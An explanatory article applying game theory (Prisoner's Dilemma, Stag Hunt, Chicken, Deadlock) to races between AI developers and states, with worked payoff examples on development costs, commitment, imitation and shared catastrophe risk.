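# Game theory of AI development races and the role of safety investment

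## What an AI development race is and how game theory describes it

An AI development race is a contest to build advanced artificial intelligence in which companies or states gain by being first or ahead, and can move faster by spending less on safety. Safety here means work that keeps a system from doing harm, such as testing it before release, guarding it against theft, and checking that it behaves as its developers intend. Economists began modeling similar contests around 1980, when they studied firms racing for a patent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work to model AI developers.

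The racers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and states, above all the United States and China. Companies compete for revenue, investors, and the chance to set technical standards that others must follow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), which gives some idea of what investors expect a leading developer to earn. States also want military advantage. A US Department of War strategy from January 2026, cited in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is subtitled "Accelerating America's military AI dominance". Fear of losing is another motive. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that a state only months behind might never catch up.

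AI developers face a safety-speed trade-off, because money, staff, computing power or time given to safety is not available for speed or performance. A developer in a hurry can shorten its testing, put fewer people on safety, or give safety researchers less computing power. UA.News reports that Anthropic recently did the opposite. It delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model (the longest and most expensive stage of building one) by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

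*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "race to the bottom" in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, yet none improves its position because the others have cut back too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always have this effect, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems all encourage investment in safety. Both descriptions can be right about different races, depending on how much each competitor gains by racing, given what its rivals do. Game theory offers a compact way to write down those gains.

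### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest model of a race, two developers each choose either to *race*, which means developing at full speed, or to *restrain*, which means holding back for the sake of safety or cost. Neither knows the other's choice when making its own, and the two choices together produce one of four possible outcomes. A developer's payoff is the overall value it places on an outcome, which can include profit, national security and the wish to stay alive.

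| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | R, R | S, T |
| **Developer races** | T, S | P, P |

In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second. A developer receives R (reward) when both restrain, T (temptation) when it races alone, S (sucker) when it restrains alone, and P (punishment) when both race. These terms come from the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where restraint is called "cooperation" and racing is called "defection".

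The analysis below relies mainly on three terms defined in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*. A *best response* is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. A *dominant strategy* is an action that is the best response whatever the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, which makes it stable, though it may not be good for any of them.

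In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs run T > R > P > S. If the rival restrains, the developer gets R by restraining and T by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets S by restraining and P by racing. Racing is therefore dominant for both, and a developer does best by racing even if it is entirely mistaken about its rival's payoffs. In the only equilibrium, both race and each gets P, though each would have preferred R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who each confess and so end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

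### Two questions that sort the games

A developer cannot change its rival's choice, so it compares only the two outcomes in the same column of the table. It prefers to race against a rival that restrains if T is larger than R, and against a rival that races if P is larger than S. These two comparisons determine the equilibria of each game.

| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Race if rival restrains? | Race if rival races? | Equilibria (without randomising) |
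|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T, R, P, S | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Stag Hunt | R, T, P, S | No | Yes | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T, R, S, P | Yes | No | One races and the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Yes | Yes | Both race |

The Stag Hunt is the standard example of a coordination game. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a rabbit goes hungry. So everything turns on what each expects of the other. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, restraint pays better when

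qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P,

that is, when q exceeds (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 3 (the exact order of T and P does not matter to the structure of the game). There the threshold is 3/4. A hunter who is 70 percent sure of his partner should still go after the rabbit, even though both would rather have the stag.

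In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and one who swerves loses face. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so each wants to swerve if the other will not, and to drive on if the other will swerve. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between swerving and driving on, so they sometimes crash.

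In Deadlock, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. The games differ in how players rank mutual restraint (R) against mutual racing (P). Players in Deadlock prefer mutual racing, so no agreement between them could leave both better off, though the race may still harm outsiders. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of cooperation between states, thinks that analysts overlook this possibility. He advises them to suspect Deadlock when they see conflict, before asking why the parties missed a common interest. He also describes the opposite case, Harmony, in which neither player has a reason to race whatever the other does, so restraint needs no agreement.

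Real rivals may not rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose racing is the dominant strategy for one developer, while a second has Stag Hunt payoffs and would prefer to hold back if its rival did. If the second developer knows the first's payoffs, it expects the first to race, so it races too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. As long as both developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, both end up worse off than if they had held back. A company can therefore be sincere in promising to slow down if everyone else does, even while it races.

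There are also more than two serious developers. The two questions still apply if "my rival" is replaced with "most of my rivals". In a many-player Stag Hunt, a developer wants to do what most others do, while in a many-player Chicken it wants to do the opposite. Oye argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows.

### Two meanings of "substitution"

Discussions of AI races often describe safety and speed as substitutes, meaning that a developer gets more of one by accepting less of the other. This safety-speed trade-off concerns a single developer's budget, whereas economists use "strategic substitutes" to describe a relation between rivals' choices. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer call firms' products strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers its competitors' marginal profits, and strategic complements if it raises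 them. Marginal profit here means the extra profit a competitor would make by being a little more aggressive itself.

In the two-by-two game, the gain from racing is T − R when the rival restrains and P − S when the rival races. Racing is a strategic substitute if the rival's racing lowers this gain (P − S < T − R) and a strategic complement if it raises it (P − S > T − R). Racing is always a substitute in Chicken, because the gain falls from positive to negative when the rival races, and always a complement in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can be either, depending on the sizes of the payoffs and not just their order. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gain falls from 2 to 1 when the rival races. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, it rises from 1 to 2.

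A race can have a safety-speed trade-off without strategic substitutes. Suppose two laboratories must take engineers off development to do testing, and each fears falling behind more than it values getting ahead. The trade-off is severe, yet if one laboratory races, the other has more reason to race too. Strategic substitutes can also exist without the trade-off. Suppose two firms can make their systems safe without slowing down, but their market has room for only one of them. If one races, the other has less to gain by racing, even though neither could go faster by cutting safety. Knowing that safety slows development is therefore not enough to predict whether a developer's rivals will race harder or back off when it speeds up.

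### Why the label matters

A remedy that works in one of these games can be useless or harmful in another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise of restraint does little, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep it. Restraint therefore requires enforcement that changes the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever races. In a coordination game, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other keeps, so both need assurance that the other will keep it. W. W. Norton gives the example of two states with troops on a shared border, neither of which wants to attack. Each will pull back if it trusts the other to do the same. In Chicken, the advantage goes to whoever commits first, because once a driver has convinced the other that she will not swerve, the other has to. Assurance can even backfire here, since a developer that proves it will hold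 back gives its rival a reason to race.

The effect of a weak penalty for racing depends on how developers respond to their rivals. If anyone who races in the two numerical Prisoner's Dilemmas above is fined 1.5, the game in which racing was a strategic complement becomes a Stag Hunt, with payoffs R = 3, T = 2.5, P = 0.5 and S = 0. Each developer then prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. The game in which racing was a strategic substitute becomes Chicken, with payoffs T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 0 and P = −0.5, and each developer has a motive to commit to racing early so that the other will hold back. Any fine above 2 makes restraint dominant in both games. A regulator who can impose only a weak penalty would therefore want to know which case applies, and cannot learn this from the ordering of the original payoffs, which is the same in both.

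Oye argues that players who expect to meet many times have a reason to hold back in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, because racing today makes the other player less likely to hold back tomorrow. In Chicken, repetition may do harm, since a driver can refuse to swerve now to build a reputation that frightens the other later. Both effects depend on the payoffs staying roughly the same from one round to the next. If a single victory brings a lasting lead, as Aschenbrenner expects, the race is closer to a game played once.

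Outsiders cannot easily tell which game developers are playing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Calls for restraint are weak evidence about payoffs, because in all four games in the table a developer does better when its rival restrains itself, and so has a reason to recommend restraint whatever it plans to do. A sincere offer of binding restraint on both sides would at least rule out Deadlock.

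Classifying races from written descriptions does not settle the matter either. Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 AI risks that involve strategic interaction to six simple games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. They told the model to be generous about fit, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity, but some of it is surely real. They treat races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects the usual label for capability races. It argues that if the winner is likely enough to lose control of its own system, nobody wants to race against a rival that holds back, and the hard part of a treaty is then verification and assurance. The cost of development can also change the answers to the two questions, because it can make racing not worth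 the money for a second developer.

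## When costly development turns a race into a game of Chicken

If a market has room for only one advanced AI system, a second developer may do better to save its money and stay out. Each developer then wants to race only if the other does not, which is the structure of Chicken. But if falling behind is bad enough, the second developer will race even at a loss. So the cost of development has to be weighed against both how much a developer gains by being alone in front and how much it loses by being alone behind. The payoffs below leave out disaster risk, which can produce Chicken by itself.

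### The cost condition

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race, which here means paying a cost k to develop some innovation, such as a much more capable model. The innovation is worth v to a developer that has it alone and a smaller amount, d, to each if both have it. A developer that restrains while its rival races gets l, which is negative if it loses customers or security as a result. If neither races, both get 0. The four payoffs are then

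T = v − k, R = 0, P = d − k, S = l.

The following analysis is worked out here from these payoffs and does not come from a published model of AI. By racing, a developer gains T − R = v − k if its rival restrains and P − S = (d − l) − k if its rival races. The second gain includes both the profit from sharing the innovation and the loss the developer avoids by keeping up.

A higher cost lowers both gains by the same amount, so it cannot change which of them is larger. Cost alone therefore does not settle the game. The outcome depends on where k lies in relation to v and d − l, the gains before cost:

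- If k is below both, racing is dominant. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if k is also above d, because both developers then lose money by racing. If k is below d, both profit and the game is Deadlock.
- If k lies between them and v is the larger, racing is a strategic substitute and the game is Chicken.
- If k lies between them and d − l is the larger, racing is a strategic complement and the game is a coordination game.
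- If k is above both, neither developer races.

Strictly, Chicken also requires l to be below 0. If l is positive, a developer that holds back while its rival races does better than if neither had raced, because it benefits from work it did not pay for. Each developer still does best by doing the opposite of what its rival does. But once l exceeds v − k, each would rather its rival raced, and the likely failure is that both wait.

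The requirement that v exceed d − l can also be written v + l > d, which means that the sole innovator's gain, minus the loser's loss, must be larger than what each would get by sharing. An innovation that only takes from the loser cannot meet this requirement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear weapons example in which building costs 1, a state that builds alone takes 2 from its rival, and neither state takes anything if both build. Here v = 2, l = −2 and d = 0, so v and d − l are both 2 and no cost can lie between them. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at any cost below 2, and above 2 nobody builds.

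### The same cost in different games

With v = 10 and d = 4, the table shows how the game changes with cost when falling behind is a mild setback (l = −1) and when it is a severe one (l = −9).

| Cost k | l = −1 | l = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 4 to 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 to 10 | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10 to 13 | Neither races | Coordination game |
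| Above 13 | Neither races | Neither races |

When development costs 6, a developer that races alone gets 4, and each developer gets −2 if both race. If l, the payoff from restraining while the rival races, is −1, a developer facing a racing rival would rather restrain and lose 1 than race and lose 2, so the game is Chicken. If l is −9 and the prize and cost stay the same, the developer would rather race and lose 2 than restrain and lose 9, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

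With l = −9 and a cost of 11, nobody can make money. Even a developer that races alone loses 1. Yet both racing is still an equilibrium, because each loses 7 by racing and would lose 9 by letting the other race alone. If a developer thinks its rival will race with probability p, its expected gain from racing is

(1 − p)(−1) + p(2) = 3p − 1,

so it races once p is above one third. Two developers who would both be content to do nothing can end up in a ruinous race because each is moderately worried about the other.

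In the Chicken case, evenly matched developers have no obvious way to decide which of them should be the one to race. In the mixed equilibrium, where both choose at random, each races with probability

p = (v − k) / [v − (d − l)] = 4/5.

Both developers then race 64 percent of the time, exactly one races 32 percent of the time, and neither does 4 percent of the time. Each expects a payoff of −0.8, which is only slightly better than conceding for certain (−1) and clearly worse than mutual restraint (0). The probability of racing can describe either a random choice or how unsure each developer is about the other's plans.

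A higher cost makes racing less likely even though the game remains Chicken. At k = 9, each developer races with probability 0.2, and both race only 4 percent of the time. But if defeat becomes more painful, with l falling from −1 to −1.5 while the cost stays at 6, the probability of racing rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

### Commitment, bluff and unilateral restraint

Suppose one developer makes an irreversible choice, and its rival sees that choice and then chooses its best response. The next table gives the payoffs in the three worked cases, with the committed developer's payoff first.

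| Game | Commits to race | Commits to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken (l = −1, k = 6) | 4, −1 | −1, 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (l = −9, k = 6) | −2, −2 | −9, 4 |
| Coordination game (l = −9, k = 11) | −7, −7 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is the only one of these games in which a developer profits by committing to race. It can commit by irrecoverably spending a little more than 1 of the 6 that development costs. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 5 before cost, so once the remaining cost is below 5, finishing is worthwhile whatever the rival does. A data center with no other use could serve as this commitment, provided the rival knows about it.

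A government could achieve the same thing with a subsidy. If it pays 1.5 of its developer's cost, that developer will race whatever its rival does, and the rival does best to stay out. But if both governments pay, each developer faces a cost of 4.5 and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both developers then race, partly at taxpayers' expense, and neither makes a profit.

The advantage of committing first gives developers another reason to race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of firms competing under a risk of disaster, lists a 1985 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole among the models driven by pre-emption, or moving early to get ahead of a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole studied firms deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The firms could save money by waiting, but if the first adopter has a large enough advantage, each tries to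 move just before the other. With two firms, adoption can come so early that being first is worth no more than being second. In the Chicken example, the leader gets 5 more than the follower, and two well-matched developers could lose that entire advantage by starting too soon.

Because a believable commitment is valuable, a developer in Chicken has reason to bluff by exaggerating its funding or progress. Its rival has reason to doubt these claims and, in the example, will back down only if it thinks the first developer is more than 80 percent likely to race. If development costs 9, that threshold is only 20 percent, so a bluff is more likely to scare a rival away from a very expensive project. In the coordination game, the same bluff backfires, because if the rival believes it, the rival will race too.

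*Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work finding that developers that overestimate a rival's capability may invest too much in their own, while developers that learn they are far behind may give up the prize. The first response fits strategic complements and the second fits strategic substitutes. An intelligence report that a rival is ahead could therefore speed up a race or end it.

In Chicken, one developer's unilateral restraint prevents both from racing at once, but it lets the rival, which may be less careful, race alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where all developers share the risk of catastrophe, when one laboratory adopts the slower, coordinated pace, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way. Their restraint therefore looks more like a complement to the laboratory's than a substitute for it. According to the paper, however, rivals'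 responses depend on how the prize is structured and need not reinforce restraint.

Chicken allows a bargain that the other two cases do not. When one developer races alone, the two payoffs add up to 3, compared with 0 if both hold back and −4 if both race. The racer could pay its rival 2.5 to stay out, for example through a share in the profits, and each would get 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with l = −9, the total is −5 when one developer races alone, so no payment could make both prefer this to mutual restraint.

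### Imitation and decisive leads

If a developer can soon and cheaply copy what its rival has built, its payoff from falling behind, l, might rise from −9 to −1. When development costs 6, this change turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, assuming that copying does not harm the leader.

But a copy may take away some of the leader's customers. Suppose imitation moves an amount m from the leader to the follower, so that v = 10 − m and l = −9 + m. Their sum stays at 1, which is less than d, so racing remains a strategic complement however large m is. With m = 5 and a cost of 6, the race is a coordination game in which a sole innovator loses 1, a developer left behind loses 4, and each loses 2 if both race. At the same cost, neither developer races if m is above 7.

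Imitation therefore leads to Chicken only if the follower's gain exceeds the leader's loss by a large enough margin (more than 3 in this example). That may happen when an idea is useful to many firms in different markets, but it is less likely when two firms sell near-identical services to the same customers. How quickly AI companies copy each other is an empirical question, and the speed alone would not determine which game they are in.

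A decisive lead, from which the loser cannot recover, can turn Chicken back into a race. In the Chicken example, if l falls from −1 to −6, racing against a rival that races is worth 10 before cost instead of 5, so at a cost of 6 both developers race whatever the other does. This still holds if the lead also becomes more valuable to the winner, because a higher v increases the incentive to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states choosing whether to pause the development of superintelligence. The model includes a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks when benefits spill over to the loser. When this advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable at a lower perceived cost of catastrophe, presumably because each state has less to gain by cheating and less to fear from being cheated.

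If imitation were immediate and complete, no laboratory could get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers this case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, and finds that all would slow to the pace they would choose together. They would slow partly because disaster risk is shared. Each laboratory's research would advance everyone's systems, so the laboratory would bear all the danger its research added. The paper accepts that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come with a lag, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

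When development is costly, full sharing also weakens each developer's incentive to pay for it. If both developers get d = 4 whenever either of them innovates, neither will spend 6 to innovate. At a cost of 3, the innovation is worth having, but each would prefer the other to pay. Openness can slow a race in this way too, though it would hold back useful innovations along with dangerous ones.

### How many developers compete

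Economists such as Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer have long studied strategic substitutes outside AI. In a market-entry game, several firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that can support only some of them, and each wants to enter only if few others do. This is in effect Chicken with many players. Some firms enter and others stay out, but the game alone does not determine which.

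Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They use an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its effort but only the winner gets the prize. The prize is artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across all kinds of problems, and its value is set at 1. If team i invests xᵢ and its rival invests xⱼ, team i wins with probability

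pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ).

Here aᵢ is the highest probability of success that the team's technology allows, and bᵢ measures how hard the research is. The team pays cᵢ for each unit it invests. It tries to make its chance of winning as large as possible without expecting to lose money, so it invests until pᵢ = cᵢxᵢ. Solving for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = ρᵢ − xⱼ, where ρᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ,

or zero if this is negative. Each unit that the rival invests displaces one unit of the team's own investment, which makes investments strategic substitutes in a very strong form.

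In equilibrium, only the team with the highest ρ invests. If two teams have the same ρ, any division of the total investment ρ between them is an equilibrium, including those in which one team invests all of it. As in Chicken, a team that could commit first would face no competitors. The result extends to any number of teams, and Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few will ever compete seriously. In 2018 they put the number at about half a dozen.

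Suppose the stronger of two teams has a = 0.8, the weaker has a = 0.6, and both have b = 2 and c = 0.1. Then ρ is 6 for the stronger team and 4 for the weaker. The stronger team invests 6, wins with probability 0.6 and expects no profit, while the weaker team stays out. Naudé and Dimitri also consider a stronger team that maximizes its expected profit. In this example, that team invests only 1.5, which leaves room for the weaker team to invest 2.5. The prediction that only one team competes therefore depends on the stronger team being willing to spend everything it expects to win.

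The conclusion also depends on what happens to the losers. In this contest, a losing team gets nothing from the prize but suffers no further harm from its rival's victory. In the terms used above, l = 0, so racing must be a substitute whenever competition reduces the prize's value to each team. A state that expected defeat to threaten its security would have a reason to invest *because* its rival was investing. Naudé and Dimitri support their conclusion with patent data showing that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated machine-learning research in the United States. That is weak evidence about who would later compete to build the most advanced systems, since the list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

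They discuss four ways for governments to influence the race: a second prize, public procurement, a tax and changes to patent law. The second prize would reward useful systems that fall short of general intelligence. In their model this makes teams invest more, because only teams that take part can win it. It raises d in the simple game and so encourages racing, whereas cheap imitation raises l and rewards staying out. Governments could offer the prize through public procurement and require developers to build certain constraints into the systems they sell. The winner would pay the tax, which would be higher for more dangerous systems. A tax at rate t changes ρ to (1 − t)a/c − b. In the numerical example, the weaker team drops out at a rate of two thirds and the stronger at three quarters. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that such taxes would need international coordination. They would also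 amend patent law, since patents could raise the returns to winning and draw in more teams, but they leave modeling this to future research.

### Whether AI races fit the Chicken reading

Few writers on AI argue outright that development races are games of Chicken. Cobben and colleagues apply the label to brinkmanship, not to capability races. Naudé and Dimitri's contest has much of the structure of Chicken, though they do not call it that.

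Most objections amount to saying that l is very low. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the United States and China are in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Root's (2026) RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between these two states, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they arrive at a coordination game because they expect a race between states to risk war and loss of control of the technology.

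These objections are stronger for states than for companies. A company can lose no more than its owners have put into it, and if it falls behind in one market, it can often enter another or buy the technology from the winner, which it may well prefer to an expensive fight. But if its executives believe that the first company to build a superintelligent system will shape everyone's future, they may see falling behind as about as bad for them as it is for a state.

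When development has a cost, a race can be a game of Chicken even under a technical assumption in *Racing to Ruin* that seems to count against it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that when a rival has better technology, a firm's *proportional* gain from improving its own is at least as large as before. They consider this form of strategic complementarity a fairly mild assumption, but their model leaves out the cost of development. Suppose two firms' businesses are each worth 10. Innovating doubles the value of a firm's business, while a rival's innovation reduces it by 30 percent. A firm then gains 10 by innovating if its rival holds back (from 10 to 20) and 7 if its rival innovates (from 7 to 14). The proportional gain is the same in both cases, as the assumption allows. But if innovating costs 8, it is worthwhile only when the rival holds back, which makes the game Chicken.

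Of the four "strategic worlds" that Roussel and colleagues identify, Subversion comes closest to Chicken between equals. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind it races for a small chance of overtaking. One races and the other holds back, as in Chicken, but their relative strength determines which one races. A difference in development costs can also determine this. If one developer in the Chicken example could innovate at a cost of 4.5 while the other's cost stayed at 6, the first would always race and the second would stay out, so neither would need to bluff.

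## How shared disaster risk changes the game

Developers pay for their own data centers, but a catastrophe caused by advanced AI could also harm developers and states that held back. This shared risk gives a developer a reason to hold back even when racing costs it nothing. The reason weakens once a rival is racing, because some danger then exists whether or not the developer joins. Shared risk therefore tends to turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. It produces Chicken only if a second racer makes the danger much worse.

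### A fixed cost that both sides bear

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c once AGI arrives. This amount represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

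Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever its rival does, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The expected gain from accelerating, before the shared cost, is therefore

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

In the notation used earlier, with acceleration as racing and the baseline pace as restraint, the payoffs are

R = (A + B)/2, T = R + g − c, P = R − c, S = R − g − c.

If its rival holds back, a country gains g − c by racing, because its decision to race creates the danger. If its rival races, the country gains the full g by racing too, because both countries will bear c whether or not it races. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if g exceeds c and a coordination game if c exceeds g.

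Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g = 2.

| Shared cost | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Coordination game |

Tripling the danger makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too. A country does better by restraining itself only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above g/c, which is two thirds when c = 3 and 20 percent when c = 10. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need both a shared view of the danger and ways to verify each other's actions.

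They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round that ends without it, both earn an interim return from ordinary AI progress. Suppose that a country which accelerates is punished by its rival's switching to acceleration for good. Let s be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let the interim return be m if both restrain, n if both race, and u for a country that races alone. Restraint then holds if

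c + (m − n)s/(1 − s) > (1 − s)g + s(u − n).

With g = 2, c = 1, m = 2, n = 1 and u = 3, the right-hand side is always 2, and restraint holds only if s is above one half. Punishment can therefore sustain restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and the countries can detect cheating.

Interim returns can also undermine restraint. If each country had to fix its pace at the start and could not punish racing later, restraint would be an equilibrium only if (1 − s)(g − c) < s(m − u). With the same interim returns and c = 3, this condition fails when s is above one half. The danger of AGI is then too distant to outweigh the interim profits from racing alone, and the coordination game turns back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

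### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 on the web forum LessWrong, replaces the fixed cost with a probability. Its two players choose whether to build superintelligence at all. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth W, losing to a rival's controlled AI costs W, and a disaster costs everyone D. If p is the probability that the winner loses control and both players are equally likely to win, the payoffs are

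R = 0, T = (1 − p)W − pD, P = −pD, S = −(1 − p)W − pD.

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once

p > W/(W + D).

Restraint becomes an equilibrium at a 10 percent chance of disaster if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 percent chance if it is 99 times as bad. This result is the post's reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. That claim is roughly right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

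Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15 percent in their model. They base this partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of those researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as permanent loss of human control. At 15 percent, restraint is an equilibrium if a disaster is more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. But they acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain, and a government may not believe them.

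Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible but not necessarily safe to rely on. At exactly 10 percent in the example above, a player would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. The next table shows how sure the player must be at higher risks, still with D = 9W. The last column assumes that losing to a rival's controlled AI is four times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if losing costs W | Confidence needed if losing costs 4W |
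|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% | 67% |
| 50% | 11% | 24% |

The post correctly states that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of defeat cannot turn the coordination game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the last column shows that fear of defeat still makes restraint harder to sustain, because a state that dreads its rival's victory needs much better evidence that the rival has stopped.

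The post makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents all later ones, so only the winner's control over its system matters. It also assumes that the chance of disaster is the same whether one player builds or both do, which leaves out the possibility that competition makes developers careless. Finally, it assumes that both players share the same estimates of p, W and D. If one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent, both will race, like the mismatched rivals described earlier.

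In the comments, one reader objected that the value of winning might exceed the harm of a disaster, since the winner could devote the resources of the universe to its own values. If W were four times D, the threshold would be 80 percent. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think this way, but suggested that a leader might want superintelligence to arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. The post's author replied that company executives might take this into account but that government officials mostly do not. The reader expected officials to start doing so around when they began to take extinction seriously. If so, the threshold will rise along with officials' estimate of the risk, because they will also see more value in winning.

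The same reader thought that a winning rival would probably not wipe out the loser and might share many of its values. If so, restraint would require less confidence. When the risk of disaster is very low, the game could also become a Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a pause, because each would gain more from winning than it would lose if its rival won.

### When a second racer adds to the danger

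Both models assume a form of weakest-link risk, in which the danger depends only on the least careful developer. Once one player races, the other can race without making a disaster more likely. Racing is therefore always the best response to racing, which rules out Chicken. The appendix to the RAND report discusses Chicken, in which each country prefers the opposite of its rival's choice, but the report's payoffs allow this only if c < g < 0. Acceleration would then have to benefit the world and also reduce the expected prize of the country that chose it. Abraham and colleagues consider such conditions unrealistic.

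They do note that the game would change if two accelerating countries caused more danger than one. To see how, suppose that accelerating also has a private cost k, and that if both countries accelerate, each suffers an extra harm c₂ on top of c. This extension does not come from their report. The gains from racing become

T − R = g − k − c, P − S = g − k − c₂.

Each country weighs its private gain, g − k, against the harm that its own decision adds. That harm is c if it races alone and c₂ if its rival is already racing. Chicken requires

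c < g − k < c₂,

so the second racer must add more harm than the first. With A, B and x as before and k = 0.5, the private gain is 1.5, and all four patterns are possible.

| First racer adds (c) | Second racer adds (c₂) | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | Coordination game |
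| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | Restraint is dominant |

In the Chicken row, a country facing a racing rival gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by racing too. The extra harm alone can produce this result. With k = 0 and c = 1, the game is Chicken whenever c₂ is above 2. The private cost alone cannot produce it, because in the RAND model racing is worth the same g whether or not the rival races.

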